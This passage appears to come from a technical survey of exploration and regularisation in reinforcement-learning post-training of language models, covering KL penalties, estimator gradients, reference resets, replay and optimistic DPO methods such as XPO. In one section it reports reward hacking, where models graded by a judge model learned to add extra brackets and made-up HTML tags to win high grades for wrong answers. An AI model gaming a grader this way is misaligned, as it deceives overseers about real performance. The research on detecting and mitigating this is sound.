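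Clip-Cov was the only method that kept entropy within a healthy range in Verma's search agent. The version trained with it was also the most accurate, though its overall score is uncertain because two evaluations gave 30.8% and 23.1%. But Clip-Cov doesn't always prevent a breakdown. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), a 7B model trained with it fell from 60.8% to 0.2% on MATH-500 between steps 3,600 and 4,000, as its responses ran up to the length limit without giving an answer. Almost all responses were failing by then, so most groups had equal rewards and zero advantages, and therefore no gradients. Clip-Cov can only remove gradients, so it had no effect on those groups.

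## KL penalties to a reference policy

An entropy bonus favours any spread-out distribution, even one spread over nonsense. A KL penalty favours only the variety that the reference policy already has. For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = E_(y∼π)[ r(y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(y) is the reward for response y and β is the strength of the penalty. HAEPO includes a KL term too. The policy that maximises this objective has an exact formula, which explains both how the penalty preserves exploration and how it restricts it.

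### The best policy under the penalty

The maximum is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To prove this, solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. (DPO's loss starts from the same rearrangement.) Substituting this into the objective cancels the terms in π_ref and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

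Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so π* is the only policy that maximises the objective. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that training on this objective amounts to matching the policy to a fixed target distribution. If the target has little variety, a perfect optimiser will remove variety from the model.

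The penalty also splits into two parts, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets out:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E_(y∼π)[ log π_ref(y) ]

One part of the KL penalty is an entropy bonus, βH(π), where H(π) is the entropy of the policy over whole responses. The other part adds β log π_ref(y) to the reward of each response y. At β = 0.1, if one response is 100 times less likely than another under the reference policy, this part lowers its reward by 0.46 relative to the other's. If the reference policy gave every response the same probability, this part would be constant and the penalty would act only as an entropy bonus.

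The KL penalty fixes the main weakness of a uniform entropy bonus. If the policy gives 1% of its probability to a token that the reference also gives 1%, the token adds nothing to the divergence. If the reference gives that token a probability of 10⁻⁸, the token adds 0.14 nats. However, the penalty is just as large for a good solution that is equally unlikely under the reference.

### Two correct responses with equal rewards

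Suppose a prompt has two correct responses, with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 under the reference policy. All other responses are wrong and share the remaining 0.90. Correct responses earn 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the weight of each correct response by exp(10), or about 22,026, so Z is 2,203.5. The two correct responses then have probabilities of 0.8996 and 0.1000, and the wrong ones have a combined probability of 0.0004.

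Nearly all the probability has moved to the two correct responses, but one is still nine times as likely as the other. A smaller β doesn't change that ratio, because it multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. At β = 0.01, their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 to many decimal places.

The penalty helps exploration here. Without it, every division of the probability between the two correct responses has the same expected reward, so nothing restores the rarer one if sampling noise lowers its probability. The penalty makes the objective highest at a ratio of nine to one, but this effect is weak. If the rarer response disappears, the objective falls by β log(1/0.9), which is only 0.011 at β = 0.1 and 0.0001 at β = 0.001.

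GX-Chen and colleagues write that this kind of training never promotes a low-support answer, meaning one that is unlikely under the reference policy. That is true only of the answer's odds relative to other correct answers. In the example, the rarer response becomes ten times more likely, and the chance of seeing it at least once in 16 draws rises from 15% to 81%.

### How small reward gaps remove variety

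When rewards differ, the target can be far less varied. For any two responses,

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = ( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) · exp( (r₁ − r₂)/β )

Suppose the reference policy finds two responses equally likely, and a reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.8. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.1, the higher-scored response becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of β = 0.001, a common setting, where the factor is on the order of 10⁴³. At that setting, a difference that a human reader might not notice effectively eliminates the lower-scored response.

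β therefore determines how a higher reward trades off against a lower reference probability. The two responses are equally likely when the reward gap equals β times the gap in their reference log-probabilities. In the nine-to-one example, suppose the rarer response scored 0.1 more than the common one. It would overtake the common one once β fell below 0.1 / log 9, or about 0.046. In a simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, GX-Chen and colleagues predicted a switch at β = 0.132, and the preferred response did change between 0.15 and 0.10.

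Researchers disagree about whether the penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that π* gives a non-zero probability to every action that the reference does, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. But a non-zero probability can be as small as 1 in 22,000, and a response that rare would appear in only about one in 1,400 groups of 16 responses. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward pushes the policy towards collapse and that the penalty only opposes this pressure, so its strength needs careful tuning. The formula supports this view, as does Huang, Xu and Li's theorem that a fixed penalty fails when reward gaps are large relative to its weight.

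### MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the rewards so that the target itself is varied. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a reward threshold for good responses. Among the good responses in a sample, it picks the one that the reference finds most likely as the anchor, z. Each good response y then gets the reward

r̄(y) = r(z) + β ( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

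and the others keep their original rewards. In the nine-to-one example, the common correct response is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while the rarer one gets 1 + 0.1 × log 9, or 1.22. The target now gives each of them a probability of 0.4999. Among good responses, the added term exactly cancels the pull towards the reference and leaves only the entropy part of the penalty. MARA is thus close to an entropy bonus that applies only to good responses, which avoids rewarding nonsense.

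The equal probabilities apply to individual texts, so if one method of solving a problem has a thousand wordings and another has one, the target gives the first method a thousand times as much probability. MARA also can't raise the reward of a good response that the policy never samples.

In the simplest test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs settled on a single answer, usually 1, which was the more likely answer under the starting model. Many MARA runs produced the two answers about equally often. The formula for the KL penalty's target distribution doesn't fully explain the ordinary runs, because that target keeps the reference policy's ratio between the two answers, yet a run can end on the less likely one. Sampling noise probably contributed.

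MARA's gains were less clear on open-ended writing. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on user prompts and scored by a reward model not used in training. It scored 1.32 with GRPO, 1.28 with RLOO and 1.45 with MARA. The average number of functionally distinct answers was 3.96, 3.88 and 4.14, in the same order, with standard errors of about 0.25, so that difference could be noise. A measure of variety in meaning was slightly lower with MARA than with GRPO.

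### Forward and reverse KL

The standard penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's responses. The forward divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference's responses. If the reference gives two responses probabilities of 50% each and the policy gives them 99% and 1%, the reverse divergence is 0.64 nats and the forward divergence is 1.61. As the policy's probability for the first response approaches 100%, the reverse divergence levels off at 0.69 nats and the forward divergence grows without limit. A forward penalty therefore strongly discourages reducing the probability of a response to zero when the reference can still produce it.

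In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has used the wrong penalty. They say that reverse KL narrows the policy and so speeds up the loss of variety, while without any penalty nothing stops the model from drifting away from what it knew. Their method, DPH-RL, uses forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two policies with their average. It draws responses from the starting model and keeps training the policy to give them reasonable probability, much like rehearsal. On mathematics and database queries, they report gains in both pass@1 and pass@k, and less forgetting on other tasks. *Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes the loss of variety to reverse KL and approximates forward-KL minimisation instead.

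GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the usual contrast between the two directions holds for models too simple to match the target. A flexible model can match it exactly, and then both divergences are zero. What matters is that a forward penalty in the objective changes the target to

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Responses with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. In the nine-to-one example at β = 0.1, the correct responses get probabilities of 0.820 and 0.091, and the wrong ones keep 0.089. The forward penalty thus leaves about 200 times as much probability on wrong answers as the reverse penalty at the same β, and does nothing to help the rarer correct answer catch up.

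The direction matters much more when rewards differ. For two responses with reference probabilities of 0.5 each, a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.01, the reverse penalty favors the higher-reward response by about 22,000 to 1, while the forward penalty favors it by about 20 to 1 (probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05). GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that both directions tend to concentrate the policy on one good region, but judging by this example, forward KL preserves far more variety when a reward model gives slightly different scores to good responses. Forward KL has no such advantage with a checker that only gives 0 or 1.

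Experiments on mathematics don't settle the question. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, compared the two directions on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. With one estimator of the penalty, reverse KL had the higher pass@16 on five of six benchmarks, including MATH-500 (84.8% to 75.6%). Forward KL led on AIME 2025 (18.9% to 11.8%). They suggest that forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful for mathematics. However, they estimated both divergences from the current policy's samples. Those samples don't include responses the policy has stopped producing, so the forward penalty loses much of its protective effect. Li and colleagues avoid this by sampling from the starting model, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

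### Why a correct estimate can give a wrong gradient

Trainers can't sum over every possible response, so they estimate the divergence from the sampled tokens. For a sampled token, let u = π_ref / π_θ. In 2020, John Schulman described three common estimators, k1, k2 and k3. The table applies them to a policy that chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, with a 50–50 reference. The true reverse divergence is 0.37 nats, and its derivative with respect to the likelier token's logit is 0.20.

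| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Gradient when placed in the loss | Gradient when placed in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −log u | 0.37 | 0 | 0.20 |
| k2 | (log u)² / 2 | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| k3 | u − 1 − log u | 0.37 | 0.40 | −0.20 |

Both k1 and k3 have the right average value. Many implementations prefer k3 because it is never negative and usually varies less between samples. But training uses the gradient, and the gradient of an average over the policy's own samples has two parts:

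∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π_θ]

The gradient of the expected KL estimate has two parts, one from the change in the estimate itself and one from the change in which tokens the policy samples. If a trainer adds the estimate to the loss, the software computes only the first part, whereas subtracting it from the reward gives an update that contains only the second.

For k1, the first part is the average of ∇log π_θ, which is always zero. Adding k1 to the loss therefore has no average effect and only adds noise, while subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient. Putting k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL, here 0.40. GRPO usually includes the penalty this way, so many runs meant to use reverse KL have in effect used forward KL on each token. Putting k3 in the reward gives the reverse gradient minus the forward one. In the example this is negative, so the penalty pushes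 the policy further from the reference. The k2 estimator has the wrong average value, but putting it in the loss gives the right gradient for a single choice.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) tested k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with RLOO. Putting k3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength tested, as its reversed gradient would suggest. Several runs with k1 in the loss became unstable. The other two combinations were stable, and k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen was about 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, it was 16% and 4%, respectively.

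That recommendation doesn't carry over to GRPO. Yao and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward before GRPO's normalisation, and training collapsed on all three models they tried. They attribute the collapse to the penalty changing the group's mean and standard deviation. If all responses in a group are correct, for instance, their rewards differ only by their KL penalties, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny differences into advantages of normal size. RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it avoids this problem.

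Yao and colleagues also identify a gap in the usual penalty in the loss. An early token affects which contexts the model reaches later, and so how large the penalty will be there, but a separate penalty on each token ignores this. Their method, Future-KL Regularized Policy Optimization (FRPO), leaves GRPO's normalised advantage A_i unchanged and then subtracts the sum of the log-ratios from the current token to the end:

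A_(i,t) = A_i − β Σ_(j≥t) log ( π_θ(a_j | s_j) / π_ref(a_j | s_j) )

The sum has the same structure as the gradient of total entropy.

### Whether to keep the penalty

According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work on RLHF for language models raised β when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below. Many current recipes use a small fixed β, and many reasoning runs have no penalty at all. *DAPO*, for example, removed the penalty on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

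NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) defends a small KL penalty. It argues that removing the penalty suits base models, which have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas NVIDIA started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already wrote coherent reasoning. In its training curves, entropy collapsed under plain GRPO. A penalty with β = 0.0001, DAPO's raised clipping limit and an adaptive entropy bonus each reduced the collapse. NVIDIA combined the penalty with the raised limit because the adaptive bonus needed more tuning.

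Yao and colleagues' results show how much the answer can vary within one family of models. The table gives simple averages of pass@16 over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO without a penalty | Penalty in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 49.5% | 50.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 59.1% | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 64.6% | 61.8% | 72.6% |

The ordinary penalty raised the score by nine points on the 4B model and lowered it by almost three on the largest one. All three are base models, so these results don't fit NVIDIA's distinction well. FRPO's large gain on the 30B model suggests that part of the dispute may be about how trainers implement the penalty, although FRPO did slightly worse than the ordinary penalty on the 4B model.

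In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) found a much larger benefit when rewards were very sparse. Small transformers had to transform strings of binary tokens and earned a reward only if the whole output was correct. With seven tokens, GRPO got 14.5% of outputs wrong with a reverse-KL penalty and 66.6% without one. With eight, the error rates were 27.6% and 92.5%, and with nine or ten, GRPO learned almost nothing without the penalty. GRPO took several passes over each batch in these tests, which makes limiting the updates more useful. Results from two-layer networks on toy tasks are also weak evidence about a pretrained language model, whose existing abilities the penalty is supposed to protect.

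Old samples are another reason to keep the KL penalty. In large systems, some machines generate responses while others update the model, so the responses may be several updates out of date. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with responses up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Both of their stable versions of the penalty steadied otherwise unstable training. When every update used fresh samples, however, a smaller penalty coefficient β gave better accuracy.

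### Resetting the reference

A fixed reference becomes more of an obstacle as the policy improves. NVIDIA observed that the KL term came to dominate the loss late in training and left little room for further learning. The k3 estimator can contribute to this even when β is tiny. If the policy samples a token that it gives a probability of 0.0001 and the reference gives 0.5, k3 is about 4,990, so the penalty for that token is about 0.5 even at β = 0.0001.

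NVIDIA replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained, and cleared the optimiser's state, whenever validation scores fell or stopped improving. The full training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours. Compared with the starting model, accuracy rose by 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding, and the average score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8. In one case, continuing the first run without a reset led to a sharp fall on coding problems, while a reset restored progress. It isn't clear how much the new reference contributed, because each reset also cleared the optimiser's state, and later runs changed the data, rewards or number of samples.

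The formula shows what resets do in the ideal case. If training reaches the optimum before each reset, every round multiplies a response's weight by another factor of exp(r/β). After i rounds, the policy is

π_i(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( i · r(y)/β )

which is the optimum for a penalty of β/i. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 in one round and by 22,000 in ten. Two correct responses with equal rewards still keep their nine-to-one ratio. Resets thus allow the policy to move further without making it more varied. If the policy has already lost a solution by mistake, a reset also removes that solution from the reference, and the penalty no longer helps to bring it back.

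### Replaying past successes

Another weakness of a fixed reference is that it protects only what the model could do before training. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) study how models lose abilities they gained earlier in training. They use the term endogenous forgetting for losses that the model's own changes cause, even though the set of training problems stays the same. As the policy changes, different prompts produce a mix of right and wrong responses and training reinforces different solutions, so the data that drives learning keeps shifting.

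An experiment to isolate this effect used the same successful responses from GRPO runs for ordinary supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. Forgetting was worse with the original order in all six combinations of model and task. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, pass@64 was 51.9% with the original order and 59.4% with the shuffled one.

One way to measure forgetting is to record the best success rate the model has reached on each problem. Attained gain is the average rise from the starting rate to that best rate, and unrecovered loss is the average fall from the best rate to the current one. The overall improvement is the gain minus the loss. With Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, standard training had a gain of 28.2 percentage points and a loss of 17.5, so accuracy rose by only 10.7 points, from 23.7% to 34.4%.

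The proposed remedy is replay, which stores successful responses and keeps training on them. Each update adds 0.1 times the average log-likelihood per token of a batch of stored successes, favouring prompts on which the model recently did badly. On the same 8B model, attained gain fell to 22.1 points, but unrecovered loss fell to 4.5, so final accuracy was 41.3%. Replay improved pass@64 in all eight combinations of model and task, and pass@1 in seven. On a puzzle that replaces digits with letters, Qwen2.5-3B reached 58.6% with replay and 31.8% without it. Standard training had stalled on this puzzle because the model no longer sampled correct answers to problems it had once solved.

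A KL penalty worked less well than replay. On mathematics, with β at 0.001 or 0.01, it limited what the model learned and still allowed more forgetting than replay, so both pass@1 and pass@64 were lower. On coding, where the starting model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, the stronger penalty preserved most of that ability but sharply reduced new gains. The penalty also didn't reliably prevent collapse at high learning rates, while training with replay remained stable at six times the usual rate.

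These results also bear on the choice between forward and reverse KL. Raising the likelihood of stored successes is equivalent to minimising a forward KL divergence from the distribution of past successes to the policy. It therefore has the protective effect that Li and colleagues want from forward KL, but only for correct responses, including those the model discovered during training. Replay had a slight advantage in the comparison, because it used the same number of gradient steps but with an extra batch of responses in each. Shen and colleagues also tested no model with more than 8 billion parameters.

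### Protection against a flawed reward

RLHF originally used the KL penalty to prevent reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward model. The reward model learns from comparisons between an early policy's responses, so its scores are more reliable when the policy stays near the reference.

How much this protection helps depends on the source of the reward. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The reward came either from a program that checked the answer or from a small language model that was given the correct answer and graded the response from 1 to 5. The table gives true accuracy after training.

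| Method | 0.5B, program | 1.5B, program | 0.5B, model as judge | 1.5B, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a program assigned the reward, the KL penalty lowered accuracy. When a judge model assigned it and there was no penalty, the 1.5B model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. In the judge runs, models learned to produce extra brackets and made-up HTML tags that earned high grades for wrong answers. Omitting the penalty is therefore reasonable when the checker is exact, but much riskier when another model assigns the reward.

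Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets with a flawed reward model. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and treated a second, stronger reward model as the ground truth. Resets raised the share of summaries that beat the human-written ones from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share was 82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them.

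Resetting the reference policy appears to do more than weaken the penalty. Training for i rounds with coefficient β has the same optimum as training once with β/i, yet on Pythia 1B no fixed β matched the resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that training takes. After the reward levels off in each round, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flatter region, where small changes to the parameters affect the reward less. They also measured higher reward model accuracy there. Their theory assumes continuous actions and a smooth true reward, neither of which holds for text, so the measurements support this explanation better than the proof does.

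Resets had a less consistent advantage on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons with reference answers for models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, while a fixed KL penalty won 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8%. Gradient regularisation, which subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward gradient from the objective, won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% without a KL penalty. It favours flat regions directly and doesn't tie the policy to a reference, but it doesn't protect against a reward model that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

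## Exploration in DPO and other preference training

Standard DPO learns only from recorded pairs of responses. Online versions of DPO sample new pairs, and optimistic versions also push the policy towards responses it has not yet tried.

### Deriving DPO

The derivation starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, rearranged to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log ( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

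Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that preference data make it unnecessary. The standard model of preferences, known as the Bradley–Terry model, uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log ( π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log ( π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ) )

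Replacing π* with the trainable policy π_θ and choosing the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable gives the DPO loss. The term r̂(y) = β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) acts as an implicit reward. For one pair, the gradient of the loss is

−β σ( r̂(y_r) − r̂(y_c) ) [ ∇ log π_θ(y_c | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_r | x) ]

The weight σ(r̂(y_r) − r̂(y_c)) starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.27 when the chosen response's implicit reward is 1 higher than the rejected one's, and rises to 0.73 when the chosen response's reward is 1 lower. Pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order therefore have more influence.

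### What happens to responses outside the pairs

Z(x) was the only term that involved all the other responses. Without it, the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so dividing both responses' probabilities by 100 doesn't change the loss. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives an extreme example in which a policy ranks two responses correctly but gives most of its probability to a third, much worse one.

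A DPO step can change the probability of a response outside the distribution that the pairs came from, although a theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states that it doesn't. The theorem can't be true in general, because probabilities must sum to 1. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 0.1, the rejected one 0.6 and an absent one 0.3, and each has its own logit. DPO raises the first logit and lowers the second by the same amount. If that amount is 0.5, the probabilities become 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. The absent response gains because the rejected one loses more than the chosen one gains. Pan and colleagues are right, however, that the loss doesn't depend on how good the absent response is.

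Measurements also show probability moving to responses outside the preference pairs. In *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell steadily during training. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found that both could become less likely in Pythia-410M, a small open model, while probability gathered on outputs in which the model was already confident. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also found that an output already likely after supervised fine-tuning became more likely. DPO can thus make the model produce responses that nobody compared, but these shifts tend to favour responses that were already likely and don't amount to a search for better ones.

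The pairs themselves can also reduce variety. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, Pan and colleagues show that the policy with the lowest loss is

π_DPO(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) ( π_w(y | x) / π_l(y | x) )^(1/β)

At β = 0.1, a response that is twice as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones gains a factor of 1,024 over one that is equally common in both. In the experiments, improving the chosen responses consistently helped, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference, so better training data require a source of better responses.

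### Online and iterative DPO

One such source is the policy itself. Online DPO draws two responses from the current policy, has a person or another model pick the better one, adds the pair to the dataset and updates the policy. Iterative DPO does the same in fewer rounds, each with a large batch of pairs.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration because new responses come only from the policy's own randomness. They prove that it can fail even with two possible responses. In their example, the better response earns a reward of 1 and the worse one 0.5, but the reference policy gives the better one a probability of only exp(−1/(8β)). If both draws produce the worse response, it is compared with itself, so the log-ratios cancel and the loss is log 2 for every policy. Training on such pairs therefore doesn't move the policy away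 from the reference. At β = 0.01, the better response has a probability of about 0.000004, and online DPO has a 37% chance of learning nothing in 134,000 rounds.

The number of rounds grows exponentially as β falls only because the proof also makes the better response exponentially rarer. For a fixed reference policy, the number of rounds depends on how rare the better response is. The result therefore states the coverage problem precisely, but does not show that a small β always makes online DPO slow.

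### How XPO works

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, changes both the sampling and the loss. For each prompt, it draws one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference policy. A person or a model picks the better one, and the pair joins the dataset. The next policy minimises

Σ_i [ DPO loss on pair i ] + α Σ_i log π_θ(ỹ_i | x_i)

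where both sums cover all rounds so far and α is positive. Because training minimises this objective, the added term makes the reference policy's responses less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other responses. A minus sign in front of the term would have the opposite effect. On average, the term rewards a larger forward KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one, the same quantity that other methods use as a penalty.

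The term follows the principle of optimism, which is to act on the most favourable view that the data still allow. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose we choose that constant so that the reference policy's responses have an average reward of zero. Averaging the formula for r over those responses then gives

β log Z(x) = −β E_(y∼π_ref) [ log ( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

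The left side is the highest value that the KL-penalised objective can reach, so a policy that gives the reference's responses a lower log-likelihood implies that better responses exist elsewhere. Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, XPO favours the one that implies the highest achievable value. Either that policy finds good responses, or the next comparisons correct the overestimate.

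Drawing one response from the reference policy gives new responses a fixed baseline. Xie and colleagues note that drawing both responses from the current policy can lead to too little exploration when β is small, even if the reference policy covers the good responses well.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and β is 0.05. The reference policy almost never produces C, the best one.

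| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Online DPO after learning that A beats B | Best policy under the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.99996 | 0.027 |
| B | 0 | 0.399 | 0.00003 | 0.0000008 |
| C | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.973 |

Unless online DPO draws C early, it learns only that A is better than B. To match the reward gap of 0.5, it raises A's logit by 5 and lowers B's by 5. This also reduces C's probability from 0.001 to about 0.00001, although no comparison has involved C. Nearly every new pair then compares A with itself, so the policy learns nothing from it. The policy would need about 62,000 draws to have an even chance of producing C.

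Now let c be the probability of C under XPO. Once the comparisons have settled the ratio between A and B, the DPO part of the objective is the same for every value of c. After n rounds in which the reference policy produced only A and B, the extra term is αn log(1 − c) plus a constant. This term is lowest when c is as large as the policy set allows. The next policy therefore favours C and soon draws it. C beats A in 62% of comparisons and B in 73%, so the new data confirm that C is good. If C were worthless, it would lose most of its comparisons with A and the DPO part would push its probability back down.

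This escape depends on finding the exact minimum. Ordinary gradient descent would be much slower, because the derivative of log(1 − c) with respect to C's logit is −c. At c = 0.00001, the term pushes C's logit up with a hundred-thousandth of its nominal strength. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the objective is non-convex, so training may not find the minimum. They expect the objective to become harder to optimise as β approaches zero.

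### What the guarantee assumes

XPO's theorem also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the allowed set of policies Π includes the best one, and that no policy in Π differs from the reference by more than a set factor on any response. The number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best KL-penalised value is then on the order of

C_cov log |Π| / ε²

multiplied by factors that depend on the range of rewards. C_cov, the coverability coefficient, measures how well a single distribution could cover every policy in Π. In the three-response example, an even distribution gives each response a third of the probability, so C_cov is at most 3. Covering a policy that always answers C with the reference policy instead would require a factor of 1,000.

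For real text, C_cov could in principle be as large as the number of possible responses, most of which are nonsense. The guarantee is useful only if the policies in Π are similar enough that testing a few responses rules out many others. The bound on the number of rounds also grows with the reward range, because it includes a factor of exp(4R_max), where R_max is the largest reward. This factor is about 55 when R_max is 1 and about 2 × 10¹⁷ when it is 10.

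### Logarithmic regret

Regret is the total amount by which a learner falls short of the best policy over T rounds. XPO's analysis gives regret that grows roughly as √T. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove a much slower rate for an optimistic algorithm with a KL penalty:

O( η d_R log(N_R T) )

Here η is the KL-regularisation parameter, N_R is the number of candidate reward functions, and d_R measures how complex that set is. Between 1,000 and 1,000,000 rounds, √T grows 32-fold while log T doubles.

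This is possible because the objective includes a KL penalty. A policy falls short of the optimum by β KL(π ‖ π*), which is about δ²/(2β) if its reward estimates have a typical error of δ. The error usually shrinks as 1/√t after t rounds, so the shortfall shrinks as 1/t and its sum over T rounds grows as log T. Without the penalty, the shortfall can be proportional to δ, and the sum then grows as √T. Because the penalised shortfall is proportional to 1/β, the benefit weakens as β falls and the policy becomes freer to move far from the reference.

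The bound applies to learning from rewards, not from pairwise preferences. A policy can also have low regret relative to the penalised optimum without having found the highest-reward response. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) extends optimistic exploration with preference feedback to penalties other than KL. Its method pairs a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, estimates rewards from all past comparisons, and adds a bonus for uncertainty.

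### Other optimistic methods

Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization (VPO) and Self-Exploring Language Models (SELM), both from 2024, also add an exploration bonus to DPO. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) argues that the general formula behind these bonuses has no effect. The formula favors reward models under which a policy can achieve a high value. But adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt raises that value without changing any comparison between responses or the resulting policy.

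Setting the average reward of some group of responses to zero removes this loophole, as in the derivation of XPO's term above. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) does this with responses from the previous policy. Li, Oh and Li accept that the terms VPO, SELM and XPO use in practice encourage exploration. Their method, General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), applies its bonus only to rejected responses, so it doesn't directly lower the probability of a response that won its comparison, whereas XPO's term lowers the probability of every response from the reference policy, including winners.

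Data-dependent Exploration for Preference Optimization (DEPO), from Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tries to measure what past comparisons have covered. It summarises each response as a list of 512 numbers taken from a frozen model's internal activations. Let ψ be the difference between the two lists in a pair. The uncertainty of that pair is

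b = γ √( ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ ), with V = λI + Σ_s ψ_s ψ_sᵀ

where the sum runs over past pairs, λ is a small constant, I is the identity matrix and γ sets the scale. The value b is large when few past pairs differed in the same direction. To the DPO objective, which it maximises, DEPO then adds α σ(r̂(y′) + b) for each sampled response y′.

DEPO's measure of uncertainty is sensible but has little influence on training. With the default settings, b is about 0.02 for a typical pair. Adding this inside σ changes the gradient by at most about 2%, and weakens it unless y′ has already become less likely than under the reference policy. As written, the term also makes y′ more likely, whereas XPO makes its reference samples less likely. It is therefore doubtful that DEPO's results come from this measure.

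### Tests on real models

Optimistic methods have shown small, inconsistent gains over ordinary iterative DPO in most of these tests. The table compares DPO with XPO after three rounds of training.

| Test and starting model | DPO | XPO | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | 27.3% | 29.4% | Xie and colleagues |
| Arena-Hard, Llama-3-8B | 24.9% | 27.2% | Xie and colleagues |
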